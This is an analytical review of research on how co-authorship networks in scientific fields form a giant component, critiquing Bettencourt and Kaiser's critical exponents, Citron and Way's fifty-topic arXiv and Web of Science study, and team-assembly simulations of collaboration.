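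For two of the fields, the two versions disagree even on the number of links. For prions, one version gives an average degree of 2.86 among 60 researchers, or about 86 links, and the other gives 2.03 among 61 researchers, or about 62. Links are never removed from these networks, so adding a researcher cannot have reduced the count. Quantum computing has 171 authors at the transition in both versions, but about 188 links in the draft and 244 in the 2015 version. Either the data or the way of counting must have changed.

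The exponents moved too.

| Quantity | Draft, seven fields | 2015, nine fields |
|---|---|---|
| β/ν at the transition | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.44) | 0.46 (0.22 to 0.69) |
| γ/ν at the transition | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.42) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.25) |
| β | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| γ | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| ν | 1.21 ± 0.01 | 1.125 ± 0.10 |
| d | 1.04 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.08 |

The two values of γ differ by far more than their stated errors. If all fields share one set of exponents, adding two fields shouldn't change γ by a factor of almost three, so at least one of the published errors is much too small. Bettencourt and Kaiser had already reported a universal exponent of about 0.35 for the growth of the largest component in 2008. This exponent corresponds to β, but it describes the component's share of links instead of authors.

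The line for P also fits worse in 2015, when it accounts for 69 percent of the variation between fields, down from 93 percent in the draft. The draft's good fit was partly due to how its fields were spaced. Five had critical sizes between 60 and 178 and the other two had critical sizes above 5,000, so the line connected two clusters, with no points between them to test whether the relation was straight. Bettencourt and Kaiser wrote in the draft that the two large fields were crucial and that more examples were needed.

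The fields added in 2015 are H5N1 influenza and carbon nanotubes, the two whose data had changed so much since the 2009 article. The new nanotube collection covers six more years than the old one but has fewer than half as many papers. If its 13,500 papers had four authors on average, its 4,190 authors would have written about 13 each, compared with about 5 in the older collection. Bettencourt and Kaiser do not describe how they compiled either new collection. Yet they also take the similar behaviour of nanotubes and nanotechnology, the larger field to which nanotubes belong, as evidence that fields and their subfields obey the same laws.

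### Why a dimension of 1 says little

d is close to 1 in both versions, even though γ fell by more than half between them. The reason may be arithmetic. The following calculation does not come from a published critique of the study, but it takes only a few lines to check.

Near a transition of this kind, the largest component is not yet alone, and a few others are of similar size. Call that size M. The largest component's share P is then about M/N. Squaring makes the biggest components dominate S, so S is about M²/N, which equals P² × N. If P shrinks as N^(−β/ν), S has to grow as N^(1 − 2β/ν). But γ/ν is by definition the power with which S grows. It follows that

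γ/ν = 1 − 2β/ν, or (γ + 2β)/ν = 1.

Bettencourt and Kaiser's formula for d is the left-hand side of the last equation. It gives 1 for any network if size means the number of nodes. They measure size that way, since their correlation length is a number of authors and can't exceed N. In an ordinary random network, for example, β and γ are 1 and ν is 3, so the formula gives (1 + 2)/3 = 1, even though the network is not a chain.

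The relation (γ + 2β)/ν = 1 is well known. Radicchi and Fortunato call it "actually very general" and explain that the dimension enters only when physicists measure a grid by its side length. A flat grid with side L has L² sites, so dividing its exponent ratios by 2 converts them from side length to number of sites. The table below uses Radicchi and Fortunato's measurements for grids, converted this way. The unusual case is Almeira and colleagues' simulation of a random network that loses, at each step, the node that lies on the most shortest paths.

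| System | β/ν | γ/ν | (γ + 2β)/ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grid | 0.055 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Three-dimensional grid | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Random network losing its most central nodes | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Seven scientific fields, draft | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.03 |
| Nine scientific fields, 2015 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A sheet, a block and a random network all give a value of about 1, so a value of 1 for scientific fields can't show that the groups form a line. It is still a useful check that P and S behave consistently.

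Bettencourt and Kaiser also mix the two ways of measuring size when they compare their results with standard theory. They compare their ν of about 1.1 with a textbook value of 1/2 and suggest that long-range interactions might explain such departures. The textbook value applies when size is measured as a length. It becomes 3 when size is counted in nodes, as it is for their ν, so their ν is lower than the standard one.

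As support, they cite a simulated spreading process whose ratios, 0.46 and 0.10, are close to theirs. The match holds for one value of an adjustable parameter that sets how quickly the chance of contact falls with distance. Because the relation above links the two ratios, matching one nearly guarantees matching the other.

Their remaining argument for a line doesn't depend on exponents. They conclude that d must approach 1 because a tree, which has no loops, connects a network with the fewest links, but a tree can branch. If every group is tied to three others, a few steps reach hundreds of groups, while in a line each extra step reaches at most two more. Lee and colleagues found a tree-like stage in research on complex networks, but the tree they described had branches. The data already exist to count how many authors lie within one, two, three and more steps of a typical author at the transition,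 which would distinguish a line from a branching tree.

### Whether ordinary random networks would fit

If d carries little information, any evidence that scientific fields differ from random networks has to come from the separate exponents. For a random network, β/ν and γ/ν are both 1/3. The draft's intervals for both ratios include 1/3, so the seven fields, at their transitions, were compatible with links placed at random. In 2015 the interval for β/ν still includes 1/3, but the interval for γ/ν ends at 0.25 and so excludes it.

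Bettencourt and Kaiser came close to noticing this in the draft. They compared their β/ν of 0.36 with a formula for networks built from cliques, found that cliques of two people fit best, and took this as a possible sign that newcomers join a field in pairs. But a clique of two people is a link, and the formula then gives the ordinary random-network value of 1/3.

The low γ/ν reported in 2015 is better evidence against random links, but it has another possible explanation. Scientists publish in teams, so S has a minimum. If every component outside the largest one were a single four-author paper, S would be nearly 4 in a field of any size. A fixed contribution like this flattens the line and makes the exponent look smaller. The formula S = 2.2 + 0.37 × N^(1/3), which combines a fixed part with random-network growth, stays within 10 percent of the published line from 18 to 6,285 authors, so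 nine scattered points aren't enough to distinguish the two formulas.

The fits of P against τ give a β of 0.50, half the random-network value. But exponents describe behaviour very close to a transition, and fitting data from farther away can give the wrong value. In a random network, raising the average degree from 1.2 to 3 increases τ tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, and the giant component's share about threefold, from 31 to 94 percent. A power law fitted to that range would give a β of 0.48 instead of 1. Bettencourt and Kaiser don't state the range they used, but by their formula quantum computing had reached a τ of about 1.3 by 2005.

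The same explanation fails for γ. Over that range, S in a random network falls by a factor of more than 50, but with a γ of 0.13 it would fall by only about a quarter. Evidently many authors in real fields stay in small separate teams long after a giant component has formed. Real fields therefore differ from networks with links placed at random between individuals, but teams that publish once in a field and leave would also produce this difference.

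The random network linking authors to papers would be a fairer comparison than one linking individuals directly. Team sizes and productivity would be enough to explain the shared curve if this network gave similar exponents with each field's actual numbers of papers and authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser did not make this comparison.

The draft tries to derive densification from the way co-authors are distributed among scientists. It assumes that the number of scientists with k co-authors falls as k^(−s), up to a maximum k that grows with the size of the field as N^b. This gives a densification exponent of 1 + b(2 − s). For quantum computing, s = 1.30 and b = 0.31 reproduce the measured 1.22. But the actual distributions at the transition were flatter than predicted among scientists with few co-authors and steeper among those with many, so the draft treats the small-scale mechanism as unsettled.

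### Responses to the claim

The most direct reply concerns the 2008 exponent of 0.35 and comes from OSTI, the office that funded the work. Its post *Why might the critical-point behavior of coauthorship networks be universal?* asks what co-authorship networks could have in common that other networks lack. In physics, exponents depend on features such as the number of dimensions and the range over which parts of a system interact. The post argues that these features are the same in all networks because any two members could in principle be linked, which makes a very large network in effect infinite-dimensional. This is the opposite of the one-dimensional picture that Bettencourt and Kaiser later proposed.

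To explain why fields would share an exponent, the paper suggests that scientists are more likely to collaborate if they share concepts, and that some combinations of concepts are more common than others. It proposes building artificial networks with this property to see whether they reproduce the exponent. The idea is testable, but it assumes that fields do share the exponent, and the best estimate of its value has since changed.

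The 2009 article by Bettencourt and colleagues appeared in the *Journal of Informetrics*. The 2015 paper by Bettencourt and Kaiser, which makes the stronger claim, seems never to have appeared in a journal. The Santa Fe Institute lists it as a working paper without a journal reference, so perhaps no referee ever asked why the critical sizes had changed.

Later researchers have mostly taken up the weaker claim, that fields form a giant component. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* cites the 2015 study, objects that a few hand-picked fields can't justify a claim about all of science, and looks for giant components in a much larger set of topics. Even if every topic formed a giant component, their critical exponents could still differ.

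## A larger test on fifty topics found by text analysis

Researchers who pick fields by hand tend to pick ones they already know became fields, which makes them more likely to find a giant component. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018), Daniel Citron and Samuel Way largely avoided picking by hand by having an algorithm sort physics papers into 50 topics by wording alone. They then built each topic's co-authorship network month by month from April 1992 to June 2015.

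### Sorting papers by their words

Citron and Way used about 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics, the study of solids, liquids and other materials. These papers had about 96,000 authors and came from arXiv, an online archive where physicists post articles, often before journals publish them.

The sorting method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a topic as a set of word probabilities. For example, one topic might give high probabilities to "qubit" and "entanglement", and another to "granular" and "friction". Each paper is treated as a mixture of topics, and the algorithm searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for the words in the whole collection. Citron and Way gave it only titles and abstracts, without authors or dates. They chose 50 topics because the results resembled recognised subfields, and found that using 45 or 55 made little difference.

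They assigned a paper to a topic only if that topic's share of the mixture was above 0.6. The shares add up to 1, so no paper could belong to two topics, and a paper split evenly between two subjects belonged to neither. The topics contain about 39,700 papers, so the cutoff excluded nearly four fifths of the collection. Graphene was one of the most studied materials of the period, yet its topic has only 402 papers, presumably because most work on graphene also concerns devices, transport or electronic structure.

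Leaving out mixed papers could hide collaborations between groups. Citron and Way therefore tried a looser rule, which counted each paper towards the smallest set of topics that made up half of its content. They report that their results also held under this rule, but they give topic-by-topic results only for the 0.6 rule.

The sorting also limits what the study can show about shared concepts. The algorithm uses one fixed vocabulary per topic for all 23 years, so it may miss a pioneering paper written before the vocabulary settled. A topic's network therefore starts with people who already use the common terms, and can't show whether groups adopted those terms before they began to collaborate.

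### Three stages and the length of paths

For each month, Citron and Way measured the share of authors in the largest component and that component's mean path length, the average number of steps between two of its members. The full sequence has the stages that Lee and colleagues described: separate cliques, a tree-like cluster and a dense giant component.

Mean path length rises during the second stage and falls during the third. Merging two components usually raises the average because it then includes pairs of people from different components, who tend to be far apart, whereas a new link inside a component cannot raise it. Suppose six groups form a line, each linked to the next, so that two groups are 2.3 steps apart on average. If this line joins another like it end to end, the average rises to 4.3. If the groups at the two far ends then collaborate, the line becomes a ring and the average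 falls to 3.3.

Random links can produce the same rise and fall. In a large random network with N authors and average degree c, the mean path length is roughly ln N / ln c. If a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 authors while its average degree stays at 2, the path length rises from about 10 to about 13. If the average degree instead rises to 3, the path length falls to about 8. Paths shorten whenever authors gain co-authors fast enough to outweigh the field's growth, whatever the reason.

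The formula also gives a reason to doubt the label "tree-like", which Citron and Way gave to topics whose path length was still rising. A random network that grows at a constant average degree of 3 would get this label however large it became, although its giant component has about 60 percent more links than a tree of the same size. Some of the topics called tree-like may simply have been growing steadily.

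### How many topics completed the transition

In the arXiv data, Citron and Way found that 22 topics went through all three stages, 17 stopped at the tree-like stage, and 9 formed little or no giant component. These counts cover only 48 of the 50 topics. Their appendix, which labels every topic, lists 11 without a giant component, so the missing two belong in that group.

Citron and Way nevertheless conclude that "a large majority" of the networks became densely connected. Twenty-two of 50 topics is 44 percent, so the phrase fits only if the 17 tree-like topics also count, for a total of 39, or 78 percent. But they report that the largest component in those 17 topics contained a small fraction of the authors, and they set no minimum share for calling a component giant.

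Some of the 50 topics weren't real fields. Three had only about 60 papers each, and Citron and Way consider them probable "junk topics" without a coherent theme. A fourth consisted of review articles, which the algorithm had grouped because they share words such as "review" and "discuss". Without these four, 22 of 46 topics (48 percent) completed the transition.

Citron and Way use the review articles as a kind of control. Their authors shared a style but not a subject, and their network stayed fragmented. Citron and Way take this as evidence that only a coherent scientific theme produces a giant component. However, the topic had just 369 papers, and no arXiv topic with fewer than 450 completed the transition, so it may have been too small. Its failure to reach even the tree-like stage is slightly more informative, since research on nuclear magnetic resonance reached that stage with 196 papers.

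They also warn that a field without a dense giant component may still be well established, because collaboration between groups is less common in some subjects than in others. They couldn't test whether the transition distinguishes good science from bad, since they didn't compare successful topics with failed ones.

### The same topics in a second database

Physicists in some subfields rarely post on arXiv, so a fragmented network there might only reflect missing papers. To check, Citron and Way applied the same 50 topics to 660,000 condensed matter papers in Web of Science, a commercial database of journal articles. They report that 27 topics developed similarly in both collections. Another ten, which they describe as experimental, formed large giant components in Web of Science because it covered them better.

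Their appendix gives slightly different figures. Only 25 topics have the same label in both collections.

| Label on arXiv | Dense in Web of Science | Tree-like in Web of Science | No giant component in Web of Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Tree-like | 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| No giant component | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 26 | 5 | 19 | 50 |

The appendix lists ten topics that became dense in Web of Science, but two of them, the Mott–Hubbard model of electrons in solids and density functional theory (a method of calculating electronic structure), are theoretical or computational. The main text also describes transport measurements as having become dense, but the appendix lists them as tree-like in both collections.

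Fourteen topics were less connected in Web of Science than on arXiv, which better coverage does not explain. For example, Web of Science files much of the work on ultracold atoms under atomic physics, so the topic shrank from 1,300 papers to 104 and lost its giant component. Altogether, 25 topics changed label, and in 22 of them the label moved in the same direction as the number of papers.

The number of papers is also a good guide to which topics became dense within each collection.

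| Papers in the topic | Dense topics, arXiv | Dense topics, Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| Under 400 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 |
| 400 to 799 | 7 of 19 | 7 of 13 |
| 800 or more | 15 of 21 | 19 of 22 |

Large topics may be more connected partly because mature fields produce more papers. But the community studying ultracold atoms was the same in both databases, so its label must have changed because of which papers were included. Researchers who find that a small field is fragmented should therefore first check how many of its papers are missing.

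But more papers don't guarantee a better picture of the field. The topic for oxide thin films had 1,116 papers on arXiv and 54,823 in Web of Science, which was 45 percent of all Web of Science papers assigned to a topic. The algorithm had learned its topics from arXiv, and it probably assigned many materials science papers unlike those on arXiv to this topic. The dense giant component that formed in this topic may therefore not represent a single field.

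### What a random sample of papers can rule out

Citron and Way tested whether the giant components could be accidental by building 100 co-authorship networks, each from thousands of papers drawn at random from the whole condensed matter collection. These networks behaved very differently from those of the topics that formed a giant component, so a large number of physics papers doesn't produce a giant component by itself.

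This is a weak test, because random sampling removes nearly all the repeat authors who could connect one paper to another. Someone who wrote 20 of the 189,000 papers has only about a 2 percent chance of appearing more than once in a random sample of 2,000. Specialists write repeatedly on their own subject, so any sensible grouping by topic would keep many more repeat authors than a random sample.

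The comparison also can't rule out an effect of team size. Large teams and prolific authors can connect a network even when people collaborate at random, and the random samples, which draw on all of condensed matter physics, don't match the topic's team sizes or productivity.

This omission is more serious because team sizes change as fields age. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) traces 72 fields using arXiv data and reports small teams in the early stages and larger ones later. A fairer comparison would use the random author–paper network, calculated from each topic's own papers.

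Some random models come close to real networks. *Gender and collaboration patterns in a temporal scientific authorship network* compares the network of authors in the journals of INFORMS, a society for operations research and management science, with a null model averaged over eight runs. The model roughly reproduces the emergence and size of the giant component. How much this undermines the link with shared ideas depends on which features of real collaboration the model includes.

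### When old links expire

Citron and Way first kept every link, then rebuilt their networks with links that expired after 2, 5 or 10 years unless the two researchers published together again. They present the results for four topics.

| Topic | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Permanent links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Large component, but weaker | Dense | Dense | Dense |
| Magnetic materials | Large component, but weaker | Dense | Dense | Dense |
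| Mott–Hubbard model | No lasting giant component | No lasting giant component | Sparse and tree-like | Appears to become dense |
| Transport measurements | No giant component | No giant component | No giant component | Tree-like |

In quantum computing and magnetic materials, researchers renewed their collaborations often enough to hold the network together. In research on the Mott–Hubbard model, the largest component grew slowly and then began to fragment when links were counted for only 2 or 5 years. The transition in this topic therefore depends on counting collaborations that may have ended long ago. Even with permanent links, the topic's classification is uncertain, because the network drawings appear to show it becoming dense while the appendix classes it as tree-like.

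Citron and Way say the right lifetime for a link is unknown. Two years may be too short, because some steady partners publish together less than once every two years. Ten years would keep links from many partnerships that ended when a student graduated.

They describe removing old links but not the authors who had them, which could exaggerate the loss of connection. Suppose a field recruits 100 authors a year and each stays for five years. After 20 years, 2,000 people have published in it, but only about 500 are active. If links expire after two years, at most about 700 people still have them, so the largest component can't hold more than 35 percent of all authors, even if every active researcher belongs to it. Removing inactive authors along with their links would show whether the current community is connected.

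### Names and authors who drop out of the count

Citron and Way first identified authors by their full names as printed, which splits some people into several nodes. They then repeated the analysis with first initials and surnames, which merges some different people into one node. The giant components were generally larger and appeared sooner with initials, but the overall patterns were similar. Because the two methods err in opposite directions, this is good evidence that mistakes in identifying authors don't explain the transition.

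Newer databases assign each author an identification number, but some errors remain. *Beyond coauthorship*, the study of transportation research, used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, and found one researcher split into five authors. Its audit suggests that unresolved splits could add at most 123 links to the network's 83,035, though a single link can join two large components. In *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026), Dahal and Seleson had to correct only one author in the Scopus database, but he ranked eighth among the people who best connect others in their network. Checking the authors who hold components together is therefore more informative than counting errors.

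The choice of whom to include can change the largest component's share even more. Citron and Way's networks include people who have no co-authors, although their drawings omit them. The transportation study kept only the 41,551 authors, out of 168,090, who had at least two papers. Its largest component has 28,005 people, which is 67 percent of the authors it kept and 17 percent of all authors. If the network included everyone, the share would be above 17 percent, since many of the excluded authors probably wrote their only paper with somebody in the component. A funder who compared the 67 percent with a figure from a study that included everyone would be misled.

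### Where a field ends

Network science shows how much a field's size depends on the rule used to define it. Citron and Way's topic for complex networks and population dynamics had 2,677 papers and a dense giant component on arXiv, but 731 papers and no giant component in Web of Science. In *Twenty Years of Network Science*, Molontay and Nagy (2020) defined the field as every paper citing at least one of three founding articles, which gave 31,763 papers by 56,646 authors. Their data run to a later date, but that can't account for most of the difference.

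Each rule has its own bias. A citation rule brings in people who use a founding idea in another discipline and may have no reason to work together. A strict rule based on wording leaves them out, but it also misses researchers who describe the same problem in different terms. An alternative is to use the ready-made field labels in large databases. *Scalable dynamic community detection on temporal graphs using graph neural networks* (2026) used them to collect 6.5 million computer science papers from OpenAlex, and reports that a language model had assigned the labels and that some papers came from law and linguistics. Misplaced papers like these would mostly add small, isolated groups and make the field look less connected than it is.

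### Later studies

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have directly repeated the fifty-topic test on a newer database. The study with the most similar method is *Research Topic Flows in Co-Authorship Networks* (2022), which used text analysis to find 64 topics each in mathematics and computer science. In the six topics whose path lengths it plots, the average path length grew suddenly between 1990 and 2000, then later fell in some of them, including neural networks. This resembles the second and third stages, but path length doesn't measure what share of the authors had become connected.

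Studies of single fields give mixed results. Peridynamics, a theory of how materials deform and fracture, began with one author in 2000. Dahal and Seleson found that its co-authorship network was a single component until 2005, when it had seven members. Separate groups then appeared, and by 2024 there were 280 components, the largest with 1,650 members and the second largest with 42. The largest had never held less than 44 percent of the authors. The field clearly has a giant component, but it grew outwards from the people who started the subject rather than forming from separate groups that merged.

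The stages don't fit peridynamics well either. The average path in the largest component became shorter from 2019 to 2021 and then longer again, so the field would have looked dense in 2021 and less so in 2024. Teams also grew, with papers by five or more authors making up 13 percent of the total up to 2019 and 29 percent afterwards.

Other areas remain fragmented. *Social nucleation* (2021) cites earlier findings that the largest component in social work research reached only about 20 percent of authors, and notes that Italian sociologists also form many disconnected groups. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) found 204 authors working on that subject, only 30 of them in the largest component. They averaged about four co-authors each, roughly as many as nanotechnology researchers had when their network joined up. Yet the citation network was well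 connected, so the groups drew on some of the same ideas without writing papers together.

Lietz (2016), in *Scale-Free Identity*, found a similar separation in research on social networks. Of the five areas he studied, economic sociology had the smallest teams but the most cohesive core of cited works. A co-authorship network would underestimate the unity of such a field, especially in subjects where people usually write alone or in pairs.

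*Beyond coauthorship*, the transportation study, divided the same authors into communities twice, by what they wrote about and by whom they wrote with. The two divisions agreed only weakly, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 1 means they match. But the study also looked at pairs of authors whose work up to 2019 was very similar and who were at least three steps apart in the network. Between 2020 and 2025, these pairs became co-authors 16 to 33 times as often as pairs in the comparison groups, which included random pairs and pairs who published in the same journals.

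This is some of the best evidence that common interests lead to collaboration, because the similarity came first. But the study looked at pairs of people, and many pairs may already have belonged to the same component. It doesn't show how often such collaborations joined separate groups, which Bettencourt and Kaiser's account depends on.

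## Simulations of how research teams form

Researchers with similar interests are more likely to write together, but a co-authorship network might form a giant component even if people chose partners without regard to ideas. Simulations can test this because the programmer controls what goes into them. If a simulation that leaves out concepts and discoveries still produces a giant component, finding one in a real field is not enough to show that its groups came to share ideas.

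### The team assembly model

*Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues, 2005) presents a simulation of how teams form in science and in Broadway musicals. The model has three main settings. The first, m, is the number of people in a team (not papers per author, as in the earlier formulas). The second, p, is the probability that a team member is an incumbent, meaning someone who has been on a team before. The third, q, is the tendency of incumbents to work with past collaborators.

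The program starts with an endless supply of newcomers and builds one team at a time, filling each place as follows:

1. With probability p the new member is an incumbent, and otherwise a newcomer.
2. If the team has no incumbent yet, the program picks one at random from the whole network.
3. If the team already has an incumbent, then with probability q the program picks a past collaborator of someone on the team. Otherwise it again picks from the whole network.

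The program then links all the team's members to one another. Anyone who goes a set number of steps without joining a team leaves the network, and their links disappear.

Suppose teams have three members, p and q are both 0.5, and the network has two components, one team of Kim, Lena and Max and another of Nora, Omar and Pia. For the first new team, the program picks Lena, then her past collaborator Max, then a newcomer, Quinn. The first component now has four members. The second new team consists of three newcomers, who form a third component. For the third new team, the program picks Quinn, then Nora, an incumbent drawn from the whole network rather than from Quinn's past collaborators, then a newcomer, Uma. The link between Quinn and Nora joins the first two components, and the largest component now has 8 of the 11 people. If Quinn later drops out while the others stay active, that component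 splits in two again.

A team can connect existing components only if it includes incumbents from at least two of them. Teams with at least two incumbents become more common as p rises, but they are less likely to connect strangers when q is higher. The table shows how often teams of four include at least two incumbents, alongside the results of Guimerà and colleagues' simulations with q at 0.5.

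| p | Teams with two or more incumbents | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | Many small components |
| 0.30 | 35% | A large component shaped like a line or a branching tree |
| 0.35 | 44% | The largest component begins to form loops |
| 0.60 | 82% | A dense component containing nearly everyone |

Larger teams lower the value of p at which the giant component appears. When p is 0.10, 19 percent of eight-person teams have two or more incumbents, compared with 5 percent of four-person teams.

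The shapes appear in the same order as in Lee and colleagues' simulation. At the transition, the largest component can look much like the line of groups that Bettencourt and Kaiser proposed, so a line doesn't require shared concepts either.

The model's settings correspond to quantities that can be counted in publication records. A share 1 − p of all places goes to newcomers, and everyone is a newcomer once, so people join 1/(1 − p) teams on average. In a scientific field, p therefore reflects the number of papers per author, m is the number of authors per paper, and q reflects how often the same people write together again. The earlier calculations for random networks of authors and papers depended on the same three quantities.

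The network's connectivity can also change while the model's settings stay fixed. In NetLogo's *Team Assembly*, a public version of the model, the network grows at first, while nobody has been inactive long enough to leave. Connectivity often drops when people begin to leave and the network stops growing. A similar drop in a real field would not necessarily mean that its groups' ideas had diverged.

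### Broadway and four sciences

Guimerà and colleagues compared the model with records of 2,258 Broadway productions and about 89,000 papers from journals in four sciences. They calculated p from the share of incumbents in new teams, then tried different values of q until the simulation matched the observed share of repeated collaborations. They also used the real sequence of team sizes in the simulation. They did not fit the size of the largest component, so comparing it with the data is a fair test of the model.

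| Field | p | q | Largest component, actual | Largest component, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | 0.52 | 0.77 | 70% | 80% |
| Social psychology | 0.56 | 0.78 | 68% | 67% |
| Economics | 0.57 | 0.73 | 54% | 50% |
| Ecology | 0.59 | 0.76 | 75% | 84% |
| Astronomy | 0.76 | 0.82 | 92% | 98% |

The predictions are all within 10 percentage points. Broadway and social psychology have nearly the same p and q, and their largest components are about the same size, although composers and choreographers share no scientific theory. All the fields except astronomy are close to the transition, defined here as the point where the largest component holds half the people.

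The model does much worse for individual journals. In 14 of the 32 journals, the largest component held between a quarter and 60 percent of authors, and for 11 of these the model predicted less than half the actual share. For the *Journal of Economic Theory*, it predicted 3 percent when the actual share was 51 percent. Some journals had more repeated collaboration than the model could produce even with q at its maximum of 1. The predictions are probably low partly because the model picks incumbents with equal probability, whereas real journals have a few very productive authors who connect many groups.

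Guimerà and colleagues also compared these values with each journal's impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite its recent articles. In economics, ecology and social psychology, high-impact journals had higher p and lower q, so their teams included more experienced people and fewer repeated partnerships. In ecology and social psychology, they also had larger giant components. The giant component held 75 percent of authors in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* (impact factor 3.9) but 5 percent in the *Journal of Social Psychology* (impact factor 0.3). Astronomy showed none of these relationships.

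"Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance" reports that leading journals tend to have a larger giant component and a higher p, the fraction of team members who have published in the journal before. The paper interprets this pattern as a sign that diverse, experienced teams perform better. But prestige could also produce it. Successful researchers may publish repeatedly in a leading journal and only once in a minor one, which would raise p and enlarge the giant component in the leading journal even if how teams form had no effect on quality.

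### Disciplines that split and merge

Another simulation, in *Social Dynamics of Science* (Sun, Kaur and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013), produces new disciplines without discoveries. It starts with one author, one paper and one discipline, and adds a paper at each step. The first author finds co-authors by a random walk through the network. At each person, the walk either stops or moves to one of that person's co-authors, favoring those who have written more papers with that person. Everyone the walk visits becomes an author of the paper. The discipline that most of them share becomes the paper's main topic, and they all join it.

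In this model, a discipline is only a label for people who collaborate. From time to time the program picks a discipline and divides its co-authorship network into two clusters. If people write together more within the clusters than between them, the smaller cluster becomes a new discipline. The program also picks pairs of disciplines that share an author and merges them if their members write together enough. It measures this by modularity, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected if links were shuffled without changing how many each person has.

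Sun and colleagues found no dataset that connected authors, papers and disciplines, so they used three that each linked two of these. NanoBank lists nanotechnology papers and their authors, Scholarometer has disciplines that users assigned to authors, and Bibsonomy has tags that users gave to papers. The model reproduced the general shape of most of the distributions, including that of discipline sizes, with a few very large disciplines and many small ones. It was less accurate on the number of disciplines per author, which averaged 3.5 in the model and 2.2 in the data.

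This is weaker support than it may seem. Sun and colleagues tuned the model separately for each dataset, setting the probability of considering a split or merger at 0.01 for Scholarometer and 0.50 for Bibsonomy, so they never showed that one version of the model could match all three relationships. Bibsonomy's 44,000 "disciplines" are tags, and most can hardly be disciplines in the ordinary sense. They also did not test whether the model could predict when a real discipline would appear. Their example of a community splitting off is quantum mechanics in the late 1920s, when physicists were responding to some of the most important discoveries in the history of their field.

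The model also can't show how separate groups join. Every newcomer writes a first paper with someone already in the network, so the network is always a single component. The model supports the claim that social habits can divide researchers into disciplines, but only the team assembly model shows those habits producing a giant component.

### How ideas could act through the settings

The team assembly model and Lee and colleagues' simulation of research on complex networks show that social rules are sufficient to produce a giant component. The team assembly model leaves open whether these rules are the whole explanation in any real field, because the researchers take p, q and m from the data without asking why they have those values. Ideas may partly explain the values. A productive new method gives people a reason to write a second paper on the topic, which raises p. A common vocabulary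 makes it easier to work with strangers, which lowers q. A problem that requires several kinds of expertise raises m.

For example, if most laboratories published on cold fusion only once because the experiment failed, the idea's failure would explain a low p, and the low p would explain the missing giant component. On this view, the simulation describes how ideas affect the network and is not an alternative to explanations based on ideas.

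The history of Broadway musicals offers some support for the same reply. Guimerà and colleagues report that the average team grew from two to seven people between 1877 and 1929, while artists were still working out the form of the modern musical, and then stayed at about seven for 55 years. The creative problem seems to have determined team size.

However, p, q and m also depend on things other than ideas. Longer grants let people stay in a field, and requiring students to publish with their supervisors adds names to papers. Intellectual progress also may not unite researchers. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, simulated scientists who respond to evidence about the correct answer, to their peers and to random noise. In their model, fragmentation into rival schools held back progress, but progress had no effect on fragmentation. Their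 schools are groups with different opinions, though, and people who disagree can still be connected through co-authors.

The two explanations predict different timing. If a discovery connected a field's groups, p should rise or q should fall soon after it, and more sharply than in similar fields without a discovery. Guimerà and colleagues estimated only one value each of p and q per field over several decades, so their results can't test this. A good place to start would be to estimate both values yearly for quantum computing, before and after the algorithms of 1994 and 1995. Running the model with q held at its earlier level would then show whether the groups would have connected anyway.

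### The growth of teams

Of the three settings, team size has the best historical record. In *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, Thelwall and Maflahi (2022) found that the average number of authors per article rose in all 332 Scopus fields. For biomedicine, the US National Library of Medicine's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation* gives averages for PubMed.

| Publication years | Average authors per paper |
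|---|---|
| Before 1975 | 1.89 |
| 1975–1979 | 2.48 |
| 1980–1984 | 2.81 |
| 1990–1994 | 3.39 |
| 2000–2004 | 4.11 |
| 2010–2014 | 5.19 |
| 2020–2023 | 6.38 |

The library recorded at most ten authors per paper for several years from late 1983, so some of the middle figures are slightly low. A few enormous collaborations do not explain the trend, because the median has risen as well as the mean. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that, for several fields combined, the median rose from three authors to five between 1991 and 2024, while the mean rose from four to about eight.

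*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found that the number of authors per paper also grew quickly in computer science, from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. In transportation research, *Beyond coauthorship* reports a particularly sharp rise after 2018 in two journals that publish a lot of machine learning, to nearly six authors per paper by 2024.

Some of this growth probably comes from ideas. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites the "burden of knowledge", the theory that research now takes more expertise than one person can acquire. Cunningham and colleagues list larger research budgets, easier communication and gift authorship (naming people who contributed little) as other possible causes. When they divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, yearly output per author fell by about 10 percent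 from 2000 to 2020. They think gift authorship may explain the drop, but acknowledge that coordinating a large team also takes time. A laboratory head who receives gift authorship from two groups connects them in the network even if the groups share no ideas.

Language models could eventually reverse the trend toward larger teams by letting one person do work that used to take several. Bianchini and Coroama studied 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE* and found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer team members took part in each research task than expected from the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in newly formed teams. But the number of authors per paper may not fall even if fewer people work on each task, and in computer science the average was still rising in 2024.

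### How much densification larger teams could explain

If an author writes k papers with n authors each and never repeats a co-author, the author's degree is k(n − 1). When k stays the same, going from two authors per paper to three doubles the average degree, while going from five to six raises it by only a quarter. Fields with small teams are therefore the most sensitive to a change in authorship habits.

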